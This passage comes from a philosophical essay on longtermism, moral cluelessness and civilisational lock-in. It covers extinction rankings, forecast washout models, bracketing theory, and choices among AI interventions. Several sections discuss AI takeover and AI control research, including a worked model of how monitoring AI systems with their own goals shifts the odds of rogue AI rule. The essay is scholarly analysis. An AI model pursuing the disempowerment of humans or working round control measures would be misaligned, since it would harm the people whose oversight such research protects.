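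Counting animals makes the ranking harder. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and researchers disagree about whether such chickens have lives worth living. If their lives are slightly bad and we simply add up welfare, enough of them could outweigh any number of good human lives. Mogensen describes another version of the total view, in which some human goods, such as art or scientific understanding, outrank any amount of simple pleasure or mild discomfort, so no number of slightly bad chicken lives could outweigh the best human lives.

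A view that counts only suffering favours the extinction of every being that can suffer. Even this view doesn't straightforwardly favour human extinction alone, because wild animals would go on suffering without us. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *comments on the weight of suffering* add that someone can give suffering special weight and still hold other principles that count against extinction.

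Attitudes to risk can also reverse the ranking. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, compares a charity that reduces extinction risk with one that works towards a painless end to humanity. He gives a long happy future a value of 10^19 units and a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a long miserable future a value of −10^19 and a probability of 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so its expected value is strongly positive.

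But a risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In Pettigrew's model, she takes the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, raises it to a power such as 1.5, and uses the results to calculate each outcome's weight. With a power of 1.5, she would prefer a guaranteed 36 units to a 50% chance of 100, which is not an extreme attitude. The happy future's weight falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's rises to about 1 in 7 million. She should then prefer the charity that works towards a painless end.

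Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the assumptions behind it. The conclusion depends on considering only a few options, since a risk-averse donor could instead try to make a miserable future less likely if humanity survives.

### One lasting order against another

Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about AI. If advanced AI leads to lock-in, a civilisation will probably last a long time whatever we do, so we can try to make it better without knowing whether it is better than extinction. Sometimes we can also avoid the disputes about creating new lives. If two orders would contain the same people, and everyone would be better off in one of them, nearly every moral view ranks that one higher.

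A lasting cruel regime is the clearest case of an outcome to avoid. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for fun. Anyone who cares about total welfare, suffering, equality or rights has a reason to prevent such a regime. Mogensen thinks that on any minimally plausible moral view, extinction would be better than a future in which a high enough proportion of lives were horrible.

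The agreement is weaker when the cruel regime also has many more people. Suppose a free regime has 1 billion people with lives worth 50 each, and a cruel one has 100 billion people, of whom 1% have lives worth −100 and the rest have lives worth 10. The free regime's total is 50 billion and the cruel regime's is 890 billion, so someone who adds up welfare must prefer the cruel one. On most other views, the cruel regime is not better. A policy that makes cruelty less likely without greatly changing the number of people avoids this disagreement.

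Most political comparisons are less clear. Chappell thinks strong liberal institutions improve humanity's long-run prospects because they protect rights and encourage cooperation and new ideas. Schwitzgebel also favours them, but notes that liberal voters won't always choose leaders who are careful about existential risk. Someone who valued safety above everything else might therefore prefer a more authoritarian order.

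The names of these orders also leave out much of what matters. "A world led by the United States" could be a democracy that protects animals and digital minds, or one that treats both as property. Democracies have treated humans better in the past, which is a reason to prefer them but weak evidence about how they would treat beings who can't vote. If digital minds vastly outnumber humans, their treatment could decide which order is better. The same problem affects comparisons of human and AI rule, since either could be good or bad for most of the minds that exist.

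### Settling the future or leaving it open

If humanity survives and people later conclude that it does more harm than good, they can still stop having children, but nobody can reverse extinction. So even someone who is unsure whether the future will be good has a reason to prefer survival. This argument assumes that the survivors would act on what they learned. In *A good exit*, Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, and that our descendants will then face a difficult conflict because their own attachments and projects will give them reasons to continue.

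Lock-in can remove the power to correct mistakes, so this argument supports preferring survival with an open future to survival under a fixed regime. It doesn't support the claim that survival under every regime is better than extinction.

An open future may also be better because people who keep thinking about what is good may come to act on it. Kruus mentions Peter Singer's view that humanity has made moral progress by extending its concern from the tribe to all humans. Derek Parfit hoped that our descendants might make the future very good, though Mogensen points out that "might" falls far short of "will". We also judge past moral changes by standards that those changes helped to create, so they might look like progress to us even if they weren't. And people built factory farms on an enormous scale while their concern for one another supposedly grew. The record is some evidence that reflection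 improves values, but not enough to estimate how much better an open future would be.

An open future is clearly better than a lasting regime of cruelty, because at worst it leads to such a regime and it might lead to something better. The comparison with a lock-in that seems good is harder. Suppose a group is 60% confident that its values are good, and that locking them in would be worth +100 if they are and −100 if they aren't. Locking them in now is worth +20 in expectation. If waiting and reflecting would raise the chance of a good result to 80%, waiting is worth +60. But someone else might impose bad values in the meantime, which would also be worth −100, and waiting is better only if the chance of that is below 25%.

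MacAskill notes that people of any ideology can see waiting as reckless, because fascists would fear a later takeover by communists or liberals just as liberals would fear one by fascists. A group that is 100% confident in its values will think it has nothing to learn by waiting, and will see any chance of a rival takeover as a reason to lock in its values now.

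## Does a limit on the horizon remove the problem?

An uncertainty horizon can mean a date after which our uncertainty stops growing, because something has fixed the state of the world, or a date after which we leave consequences out of the decision. If uncertainty stops growing in year 30, a forecast for year 1,000 is no worse than one for year 30, so the far future counts for more. A cut-off at year 30 would instead give no weight to anything that happens later.

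### When uncertainty stops growing

Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist who cares equally about every future year but finds later years harder to predict. For each year *t* she has an estimate of how much good an action will do, which he calls a signal. The signal is the true benefit plus a random error. The errors average out to zero, so the signals are unbiased, but their variance, *f*(*t*), grows with time. Before she sees any signal, she expects the action to do no good or harm, and the variance of her belief about each year is σ². If the beliefs and errors follow normal distributions, her best estimate of the benefit in year *t* is the signal multiplied by a weight,

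*D*(*t*) = σ² / (σ² + *f*(*t*)).

Suppose that σ² is 1 and that the variance of the noise grows by 0.1 a year. After 10 years the two variances are equal, so she gives the signal a weight of 0.5. After 1,000 years the weight is about 0.01. But if a lock-in fixes the state of the world in year 30 and the noise stops growing, the weight stays at 0.25 from then on.

| Year | Weight if noise keeps growing | Weight if noise stops growing in year 30 |
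|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.25 |

If the signal is 1 unit a year for a million years, the weighted total is about 115 units when the noise keeps growing and about 250,000 when the noise stops growing.

This can change which project looks best. In one of Webb's illustrations, a bednet programme seems to produce 100 years of healthy life annually for 70 years, while another project seems to produce 50 annually from year 200 to year 1,000. At face value, the totals are 7,000 for the bednets and 40,000 for the later project. The weights in the middle column reduce these to about 2,080 and 790, which puts the bednets ahead. If the noise stops growing in year 30, the totals are about 2,390 and 10,000, and the later project is ahead again.

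The weighted total also depends on how fast the noise grows. Webb shows that a steady signal that lasts forever has an infinite total if the variance grows in proportion to time or more slowly, and a finite total if it grows faster. For example, if the variance is 0.1 × *t*² instead of 0.1 × *t*, an endless signal of 1 unit a year has a weighted total of only about 5 units.

In *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a Rethink Priorities report, David Rhys Bernard estimates this growth from eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming. He used the trials' early results to predict their later ones, over periods of up to 20 years, and compared the predictions with what happened. The noise grew so slowly that he could not rule out zero growth. If it continues to grow in a straight line at his preferred rate, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1%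 after 6,168. But the weight falls to 10% after 68 years if the growth speeds up over time, and after 13,276 if it slows down. We can't tell from 20 years of data which of these curves is right. Rethink Priorities also notes that the weight would not fall at all if our prior uncertainty grew as fast as the noise.

None of the trials contained anything like a lock-in, so they provide no evidence on whether noise would stop growing after one. Webb says his model does not suit attractor states, which become more predictable once the world has entered them, and recommends Tarsney's model for those. A simple way to adapt his model is to add a year when noise stops growing, but the weight then stays level only if nothing later undoes the lock-in.

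The weight also never rises again. People alive in year 40 may know which regime won, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose a policy today. Her forecast for every later year is only as good as her forecast of the lock-in. If the lock-in came in year 100 instead of year 30, the weight would settle at 0.09. She also has to predict what difference her policy would make. As Webb points out, this is different from predicting what will happen, and researchers know much less about how well people do it.

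### The signals have to be unbiased

In the model, far-future signals can be extremely noisy and still be useful, because their errors average out to zero. Bernard's forecasts initially underestimated the programmes' benefits by 0.047 standard deviations on average, so he added that amount to each forecast to bring the average error to zero. He could do this because the trials had finished and he knew the results, but nobody can check a forecast of the next million years in this way.

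Suppose the signal is still 1 unit a year, but we think it could be too high by up to 2 units or too low by up to 1. The corrected signal is then between −1 and +2 units a year. If the noise keeps growing, the weighted total over a million years is between −115 and +230 units. If the noise stops growing in year 30, the total is between about −250,000 and +500,000 units. Locking in the state of the world therefore makes the possible gains and losses about 2,000 times as large, but we still don't know whether the total is positive or negative.

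Someone who put equal weight on every possible bias would correct the signal to +0.5 and conclude that the action is good. DiGiovanni denies that what we know about our biases supports any such weighting. The model can't refute him, because it assumes we have solved the problem he raises.

The prior raises a similar difficulty. An altruist who knows nothing about an action expects it to have no effect on balance, and Rethink Priorities defends this starting point with the principle of indifference and the observation that most social programmes don't work. As the noise grows, her estimate moves towards that prior, so it approaches zero only because the prior is zero. In year 1,000 of the example, the signal gets 1% of the weight and the prior gets 99%. If her prior could reasonably be anything from −0.1 to +0.1 units a year, her final estimate runs from about −0.09 to +0.11. Her estimate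 of the far effects depends almost entirely on a number she had no evidence for, so those effects have not washed out.

### Actions with infinitely many effects

The other kind of horizon leaves far effects out altogether. Schwitzgebel defends one in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, partly on the basis of physics. On the simplest reading of current theory, time will never end. Random fluctuations will still occur long after the last stars burn out, and with unlimited time some will be large enough to form new galaxies. If you raise your hand now, you disturb particles that go on to disturb others, and this eventually affects what happens in those galaxies. A displaced particle of light might trigger an astronomer's instrument and make her career, or give a diplomat cancer and so lead to a war. Almost every action would have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

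Let *m* be the ordinary benefit of giving a million dollars to charity, and *n* the ordinary benefit (presumably negative) of using the money to burn down a neighbour's house. Counting all their effects, the donation is worth *m* + ∞ − ∞ and the arson is worth *n* + ∞ − ∞. Neither sum has a value, so we can't compare them. If we assume good effects outweigh bad ones in the long run, both totals are infinite, and the donation is no better than the arson.

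Doubting the physics doesn't help. Someone who thinks the universe has only a 0.1% chance of being like this still has to work out 0.999*m* + 0.001 × (∞ − ∞), which is also undefined. She also can't assume that the good and bad effects eventually cancel, because the running total of an endless random series of gains and losses can swing any distance in either direction.

Philosophers have extended decision theory to some infinite cases, for example by comparing two options place by place. Schwitzgebel doubts that any of these extensions covers this case, but he allows that a future one might.

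If the argument works, it is a problem for everyone who counts all consequences, including someone deciding between funding bednets and granting a sick child's wish. It is a reason to leave out some effects, but not to set the cutoff at a billion years or a thousand. A longtermist could ignore only what happens after the universe runs down, because nobody can predict anything about it, and still count trillions of years. Schwitzgebel thinks this reply is reasonable but has a drawback. If longtermists ignore one period because they are ignorant about it, he can ask why they don't ignore earlier periods for the same reason.

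### Planning for a thousand years

Schwitzgebel's stories about dolphins and nuclear war are meant to show that our ignorance starts long before the billion-year mark. He accepts that events a billion years away matter morally, but he would not use them even to break a tie between two otherwise equally good actions. Thinking about them takes effort, and he worries that it encourages bad habits, such as authoritarian fantasies or neglect of people who are already suffering. Because people tend to be overconfident forecasters, he also expects that when billion-year reasoning changes a decision, the change will usually be for the worse.

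A thousand-year horizon seems more manageable to him. Dolphins won't evolve a civilisation by then, at least without our help, and a nuclear war would plausibly make those thousand years worse. He still expects only modest forecasts on this scale, since a medieval scholar would have struggled to predict the effects of the Song dynasty's reunification of China.

Schwitzgebel says only that the cut-off lies somewhere between a thousand and a billion years, and mentions ten thousand, a million and ten million as possibilities. The choice can determine whether a project has a net gain or a net loss. Suppose a project costs 5,000 units today and will produce 1 unit a year for a very long time. It has a net loss of 4,000 units if the cut-off is 1,000 years, and a net gain of 5,000 if the cut-off is 10,000 years.

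Webb's weights are a more gradual alternative, because they shrink as forecasts get worse but never reach zero. They don't single out a thousand years as the place to stop. In the earlier example, where the noise kept growing by 0.1 a year, about 60% of the million-year total came after year 1,000. If the variance grew with the square of time instead, that share would be about 0.2%. A cut-off at a thousand years is therefore a good approximation if forecasts get worse fast enough, but nobody has measured how fast they do.

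Schwitzgebel suggests treating the far-future effects as exactly balanced. This is right when the evidence is symmetrical, but his own stories give different reasons for opposite conclusions, which is not the same as symmetry. He also suggests a default rule, on which we add nothing for the far future unless we have strong enough evidence. This is more plausible, because a decision rule doesn't have to be an estimate, so someone can follow it without claiming that the far-future effects are zero. But a person who believes that she ought to do whatever has the best total consequences can't accept the rule so easily, since the effects it leaves out may be most of what matters.

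The cut-off may also leave the donor clueless about the consequences that fall before it. A bednet donation affects the size of the population within decades. At ten billion lives a century, the next thousand years contain 100 billion lives. A donation that saves one child would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of imminent extinction by more than about 1 in 100 billion. This threshold is 100,000 times larger than the 1 in 10^16 in Mogensen's example, so the donor can tolerate much more uncertainty, but it is still far smaller than any change in risk she could measure.

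Suppose a lock-in in year 50 will decide which of two regimes lasts until year 1,000,000, and the better regime is worth 1 unit more per year. A policy brings an immediate benefit of 15 units but lowers the chance of the better regime by one percentage point. Up to year 1,000, the expected loss is 0.01 × 950, or 9.5 units, so a planner with a thousand-year cut-off adopts the policy. Over the whole period, the expected loss is about 10,000 units. She knows this when she decides, but under the cut-off she leaves out all losses after year 1,000.

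Schwitzgebel can reply that she doesn't know it, since he doubts that a rigid world government would last or keep later generations to our values. But if these doubts about persistence are right, they already lower the estimate, and no cut-off is needed. He also concedes that if we could completely destroy the Earth today, it would be reasonable to expect the billion-year future to be much worse. So even for him, the date is a rough guide to what we can't foresee, and a sufficiently clear effect can be an exception.

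### Leaving out what we are clueless about

If the real concern is ignorance, we could exclude effects based on how clueless we are about them instead of when they happen. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, a reply to DiGiovanni, defends a related idea. It grants that we can't choose rationally by total expected value but argues that impartial motives can still guide rational choices.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), including DiGiovanni, develop a theory of this kind in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They note that discounting by date would not track how clueless we are, since we can be more clueless about some near effects than about some later ones. They use imprecise credences and divide an action's effects among "beneficiaries", who may be people, periods in people's lives or regions of space and time. Bracketing means setting aside the beneficiaries about whom we are clueless and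 deciding by the effects on the rest.

Their main example simplifies a donor's choice between bednets and a wish. The bednets are worth 10 units to one child, and the wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if the world uses up its resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance that the world uses them up is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for bednets. The total expected value of the wish is 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6 units, and that of the bednets is between −60 and +15. Because 6 falls within that range, comparing total consequences doesn't settle which option is better. If the donor sets future generations aside, she compares 10 units with 1 and buys the bednets.

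The theory has two forms. In *bottom-up* bracketing, we consider each beneficiary separately, drop those for whom neither option is definitely at least as good, and add up the effects on everyone else. In *top-down* bracketing, we look for the largest groups whose total effects allow a definite comparison. If those totals don't favor different options, we follow them.

Both forms favour the bednets, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose a government has to choose between plans A and B and has no idea how likely next year is to be wet.

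| Plan and weather | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wet year | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, dry year | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, wet year | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, dry year | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Plan B does more good whatever the weather. But Ben is better off under A in a wet year and under B in a dry one, and the reverse is true for Cal, so we can't say which plan is better for either of them. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out Ben and Cal and chooses A because of Ann's 1 unit. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and chooses B because it is definitely better for them as a group. This is why Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the bottom-up form as a response to cluelessness that focuses on individual people.

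Top-down bracketing also gives an odd result if we add a fourth person, Dee, whose results are the same as Ann's. It favours A for Ann and Ben on their own, and for Cal and Dee on their own, but B for all four together. Kollin and colleagues accept this, since Ben and Cal give a strong reason for B only when we count them together.

### Going round in circles

More seriously, both forms can rank options in a circle. This can happen with three options and two people when, again, we have no idea how likely a wet year is.

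| Option | Wet year: Ann, Ben | Dry year: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

We don't know whether X or Y is better for Ben, so we prefer X because it is better for Ann. We also don't know whether Y or Z is better for Ben, so we prefer Y for the same reason. But in both kinds of year, Ben gains more than Ann loses if we choose Z instead of X, so we prefer Z to X.

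Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can be a guide to choosing between two options rather than a description of which is better, with a further rule for larger sets that permits all three options here. But someone who follows the rankings can still lose out over a series of choices. Suppose she has X and will have the chance to swap it first for a slightly worse version of X, then for Y and finally for Z. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take Z over X at the last step. Refusing Y at the step before would therefore leave her with Z, and she prefers Y to Z, so she would take Y. This makes her first choice one between Y and the worse version of X. Bracketing favours the worse version of X, so she takes it, even though she could have kept X by refusing every swap.

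To avoid this, they compare whole plans instead of single swaps. They first rule out any plan that is worse than another available plan on every probability function when all beneficiaries are counted. Taking the worse version of X is such a plan, because she could have waited for Z. They use bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. Here, she keeps X at first and then swaps it for Y. This prevents the loss, but it sometimes requires her to go against how bracketing ranks two options on their own. They also suspect that the method may fail to recommend gathering useful information, and say they aren't confident it is the best version.

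### Does bracketing justify ignoring the far future?

Brian Hedden objects to ignoring people in this way. If neither option is better for someone, but the two aren't equally good for her either, her interests are not in balance, so a small benefit to someone else need not settle the matter. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes what they deny. On their view, or at least its bottom-up form, a person about whom we are clueless gives us no reason either way. They admit that they still have to justify this view, and they do so by arguing that it gives the intuitively right answer in cases like the bednets. That will persuade people who share the intuition, but it gives those who think the donor has no reason to prefer bednets little reason to change their minds.

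The result can also depend on how we divide up the future. Suppose a policy does 5 units of good now, and later benefits one region by 50 units and harms another by between 20 and 80. If we treat the future as one beneficiary, the later effect is between −30 and +30. We are clueless about whether that is good or bad overall, so we set it aside and adopt the policy. If we treat the regions as two beneficiaries, we know that the policy is good for one and bad for the other, so we can't set either aside. The total is then between −25 and +35, and neither form of bracketing gives a verdict. Counting individual people instead is also difficult, because our actions affect who will be born, and it is hard to say what an action does for someone who would not otherwise exist. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better for this reason, but we would still have to decide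 where to draw the lines.

Bracketing handles lock-in better than a fixed date. If we know that a policy makes a good lock-in more likely, we still count its effects, however long they last. Kollin and colleagues accept that we may know the value of some lock-ins, but they share Friederich's doubt that we know which actions lead to them. They conclude that bracketing usually favours near-term benefits. So the lock-in argument can succeed under bracketing only if its supporters can defend the steering and ranking premises.

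A small change in the evidence can then reverse the decision. Suppose a policy costs 5 units now and has a far effect of between −10 and +2,000. We are clueless about the far effect, so we set it aside and reject the policy because of its cost. If new evidence raises the lower limit from −10 to +10, the far effect counts in full and the policy is worth between +5 and +1,995, so we accept it. Supporters of bracketing can say that this is just what happens when we stop being clueless, but bracketing still makes the decision depend heavily on the exact limit of a range that nobody can measure precisely.

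The problem can also arise in the near term. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, an online post about the theory, points out that unawareness can affect any beneficiary. If our effects on people in the near future are complex or unfamiliar enough, we may have to set those people aside too.

### Bracketing moral views

*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the same idea to moral views instead of beneficiaries. People who are unsure which moral view is right might score an action on each view, multiply each score by their confidence in that view, and add the results. But if one view gives no definite score, the total is indefinite too.

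Suppose a woman has promised to spend Saturday with a sick friend but could campaign for a new law instead. She is 60% confident that only total consequences matter, and on that view campaigning is anywhere from 1,000 units worse to 1,000 units better than keeping her promise. She is 40% confident in a view on which breaking the promise is 10 units worse. Her weighted total for campaigning runs from −604 to +596. With metanormative bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of views that, taken together, let her compare the two actions. Here the only such group is the view about promises, so she visits her friend.

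A commenter on the EA Forum thought it arbitrary to group by moral views. Suppose someone believes that only total consequences matter but isn't sure whether far effects fade. She knows what to do if they fade but is clueless if they don't. Metanormative bracketing doesn't let her set the clueless case aside, because her uncertainty is about facts within a single moral view. But if she were unsure whether bracketing itself was the right moral theory, she could set aside the view that leaves her clueless and act on the near-term effects. DiGiovanni agreed that some suspicion of giving moral views this special status was fair, though he still favoured doing so.

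He does not claim that the method identifies which actions improve the far future. The woman who visits her friend still has no idea whether the campaign would have made the next million years better or worse.

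## What does this mean for choosing AI interventions?

Someone who wants to influence a lock-in point through work on AI has at least five options. She can reduce the risk of extinction or AI takeover, stop a small group from gaining extreme power, shape the values of AI systems, slow AI development, or fund research and save resources for later. The lock-in argument is stronger for some of these options than for others. The table below rates the argument's premises on the evidence so far, though the ratings are judgment calls.

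| Intervention | Lock-in it targets | Strongest premise | Weakest premise | One way to backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of extinction or AI takeover | Human extinction, or lasting rule by AI systems | Persistence | Steering for extinction, ranking for takeover | Safety measures make companies complacent about dangerous systems |
| Preventing extreme concentration of power | A permanent regime run by a few people | Ranking | Steering | Rivals who share power race each other and neglect safety |
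| Shaping the values of AI systems | Values that AI systems go on enforcing | Persistence | Ranking | Developers fix values that people would later have rejected |
| Slowing development or keeping commitments reversible | Any lock-in that comes before people are ready | Ranking | Steering | Careful developers slow down and careless ones overtake them |
| Research and capacity-building | Whichever lock-in later seems most important | Ranking, which can wait | Arrival, because the results must come in time | The findings help somebody build dangerous systems sooner |

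Steering is a problem even for projects with a clear aim, because work against one lock-in can make another more likely. Suppose a project makes AI systems more obedient. This lowers the probability of AI rule by 11 percentage points, but only 10 of those points go to rule by benevolent people. The other point goes to rule by malevolent people, who can use obedient systems too. DiGiovanni uses these percentages to argue that we can rank the outcomes without knowing whether the project is good. With invented values, suppose benevolent rule is 1 unit better than AI rule. If malevolent rule is 5 units worse than AI rule, the project is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 5, or +0.05. If it is 20 units worse, the project is worth −0.1.

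Ranking is harder for projects that shape values. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a campaign for the welfare of digital minds might prevent terrible mistreatment of AI systems and encourage them and humans to cooperate, but it might also make people unwilling to keep dangerous systems under control. A commenter on the EA Forum found this second outcome very implausible because it requires misaligned AI systems that could take over only with the help of public sympathy. He added that if people try hard to find a convincing way for a campaign to backfire and can't, that is evidence that there isn't one. This is reasonable if they searched widely, but it doesn't show how much good the campaign would do.

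### AI control as a test case

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third essay in his sequence, DiGiovanni applies his argument to AI control. This is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm even if they have goals of their own, for example by monitoring what they do. He assumes that control research affects the far future only by changing which of four lasting outcomes occurs:

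| Lasting outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AI systems disempower humans, lock in their own values and start settling space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: fairly benevolent humans lock in their values and start settling space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: fairly malevolent humans do the same | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
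| Other: everything else, including a war that prevents space settlement | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

To find the value of control research, he multiplies each change in probability by the value of the outcome and adds the results. For instance, suppose the research lowers the chance of Rogue by 2 points and raises Benevolent by 1 point, Other by 0.9 and Malevolent by 0.1. If the outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, 0 and −0.2 respectively, the total is

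−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058.

He gives three pairs of estimates, all within his ranges. Within each pair, a change to part of the estimate reverses the sign.

| What changes within the pair | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent is worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Research lowers Rogue by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 at the expense of Other | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
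| Research raises Benevolent by 0.2 points, or raises it by 0.04 and Other by 0.16 | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The first pair is about ranking. For example, DiGiovanni suggests that people might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, so a future run by fairly benevolent people could be worse than one run by AI systems. The other two pairs are about steering. Control research might make companies complacent, or it might change the race between them in a way that leads to a war with new weapons. He concludes that the overall value of the research has no definite sign, because any way of weighting the estimates would be arbitrary.

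The total for the first pair also depends on more than whether Benevolent is better than Rogue. If Benevolent is worth 1 and Rogue 0.7, the total is still negative, at −0.0042. Control removes 2 points of probability from Rogue, but only half of that goes to Benevolent. Most of the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing in this estimate. With Rogue at 0.7, Benevolent has to be worth more than 1.42 for the total to be positive. The result therefore depends heavily on what would replace AI rule, and "Other" covers everything from a ruined planet to a thriving civilisation that has locked nothing in.

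A commenter asked why DiGiovanni guessed the change in the probability of Other instead of Malevolent. Malevolent is much easier to picture, so it seems odd to leave its change to be inferred from the other guesses. If his three guessed ranges are independent, control research could change the chance of malevolent rule by up to 4.6 percentage points in either direction, more than he allows for AI takeover itself.

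This is a fair criticism of the model, but correcting it still leaves the sign undetermined. Suppose we guess instead that the chance of Malevolent changes by at most 0.1 points either way, and treat Other as the remainder. The range for Other is then −2.1 to +2.6 points, as in DiGiovanni's table. His first and third pairs also satisfy the new limit, and they still have opposite signs.

A stronger objection is that the ranges nearly guarantee the conclusion. DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and that their arbitrariness is the point, because nobody has a reason to choose narrower ranges. The model therefore shows what follows if our knowledge is this poor, but doesn't show that it is. A supporter of control research could defend narrower ranges, for example by studying whether companies that adopt monitoring become less careful in other ways.

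### Slowing frontier AI

Proposals to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, are attempts to delay a lock-in. Their supporters claim slower development would give researchers time to make systems safe and governments time to write rules. They also hope companies would cut fewer corners if their rivals slowed down too.

The most obvious danger of a slowdown is that only careful developers will slow down. Suppose there is now a 20% chance that a careless developer builds the decisive system first. The chance of a good outcome is 80% if a careful developer gets there first and 50% if a careless one does, or 74% overall. A slowdown gives careful developers more time, which raises the chance of a good outcome if they win from 80% to 90%. It then helps only if the chance that a careless developer wins stays below 40%. If we know only that this chance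 would be between 30% and 50%, the overall chance of a good outcome is between 70% and 78%, so we can't say whether the slowdown helps.

An agreement covering every major developer would help keep careless ones from taking the lead. But someone would have to inspect companies in many countries and stop those that cheated. An authority strong enough to do this could become dangerous if a small group captured it. Developers might also stockpile chips during the delay and then move faster than before, so the delay would gain less time than it seemed to.

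Some people who broadly trust forecasts of AI risk don't trust them for choosing interventions. The commenter who rejected the story about digital minds thinks we can predict some far-future matters, such as the badness of extinction, but not "the value and sign of a very near-term AI Pause". Jesse Clifton raises a related problem in the judges' comments on the EA Forum's essay competition, published in *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). For someone at a fairly responsible AI company, staying may be the best thing she can do under one reasonable set of probabilities, but under another it may be a terrible choice, and she should leave and campaign for a pause.

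Keeping commitments reversible is less drastic than stopping development. A government could give an AI system authority over part of its army for five years and require a new vote to renew that authority. This guards against mistakes only if people still have the power to refuse when the five years are up. Reversibility also makes safeguards easier to undo. If a ban on AI-run surveillance expires every five years, a later government that wants such surveillance only has to wait for the ban to expire.

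### Is it safe to learn and wait?

Delay is worth more if people learn something in the meantime. Learning seems safe even for the clueless, because a person who knows more can usually still do what she would have done without that knowledge. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tests the idea that acting and learning from the results is better than holding back. Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and ran its simulations. Dan Pandori chose the line of argument, read the code, reproduced the results and entered the essay in the competition.

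In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times between ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects are harmful, and the agent sees a noisy result each time it tries one. The essay compares three kinds of agent:

- The precise agent has one probability function. It tries a project when a value drawn at random from its current beliefs about that project is above zero and higher than the values drawn for the others.
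- The cautious agent has imprecise credences and tries a project only if its expected value is positive on every probability function in its set.
- The free-picking agent has the same credences as the cautious one, but picks at random among the options that maximality permits.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free-picking agent about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. An agent that knew the best project from the start would earn about 770. The cautious agent earned nothing because it never acted. It began with estimates from −1.5 to +1.5 for each project, so no project was definitely better than doing nothing, and it never got the data that would have narrowed the range. The free-picking agent began with eleven permissible options and had one left by the end. In this simulation, imprecise credences therefore made little difference to earnings unless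 the agent treated them as a reason to do nothing.

The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions and never sees the result. One action does exactly as much good as the other does harm. An agent that follows its best guess does no better than one that tosses a coin. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about decisions of this kind.

The third model allows one kind of feedback. An agent can stay in a familiar field, where it earns 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new field turns out to be good and yields 2 units per step. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 units and goes back. With 10 steps, entering is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 0.84. The threshold falls to 0.34 with 100 steps and 0.09 with 500. So an agent with 500 steps left should enter even if it knows only that *p* is between 0.15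 and 0.9, because entering has the higher expected value at every *p* in that range.

DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended doing nothing by default, because he thinks impartial reasons don't favour that option either. He also said that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the sign of an action's expected value, and the third model requires discovering all of them.

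His last reply was that we don't know how many steps we have. In the model, at *p* = 0.15, entering gains about 32 units over 500 steps but loses about 28 over 100, so an agent that doesn't know whether it has 100 or 500 steps left can't tell whether to enter. AI researchers have the same difficulty, because nobody knows how much time is left before a lock-in.

The model also excludes lock-in, because the agent always recovers from a bad discovery. Suppose that entering a bad field traps the agent there at 0 units per step. Entering then gains 1 unit per step if the field is good and loses 1 unit per step if it is bad, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.5, however long the horizon. An agent who can only place *p* between 0.15 and 0.9 can't tell whether to enter. Learning by acting is therefore much safer before a lock-in point, and in areas where mistakes can be undone, than when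 the action might cause a lock-in.

### Learning as a means to almost any end

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment on the EA Forum, defends learning by appealing to instrumental convergence. This is the idea that some means, such as knowledge, resources and staying alive, are useful for almost any goal. If someone could in principle learn to compare two policies, it seems odd to say she has no reason to try. People who want to cure a disease or run a business have good reason to learn about it, and the commenter sees nothing about impartial altruism that would make knowledge useless or harmful.

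The comment also includes some caveats. Gathering information takes time and money, and a person with imprecise credences may sometimes have reason to pay to avoid even free information. New information can widen her range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation.

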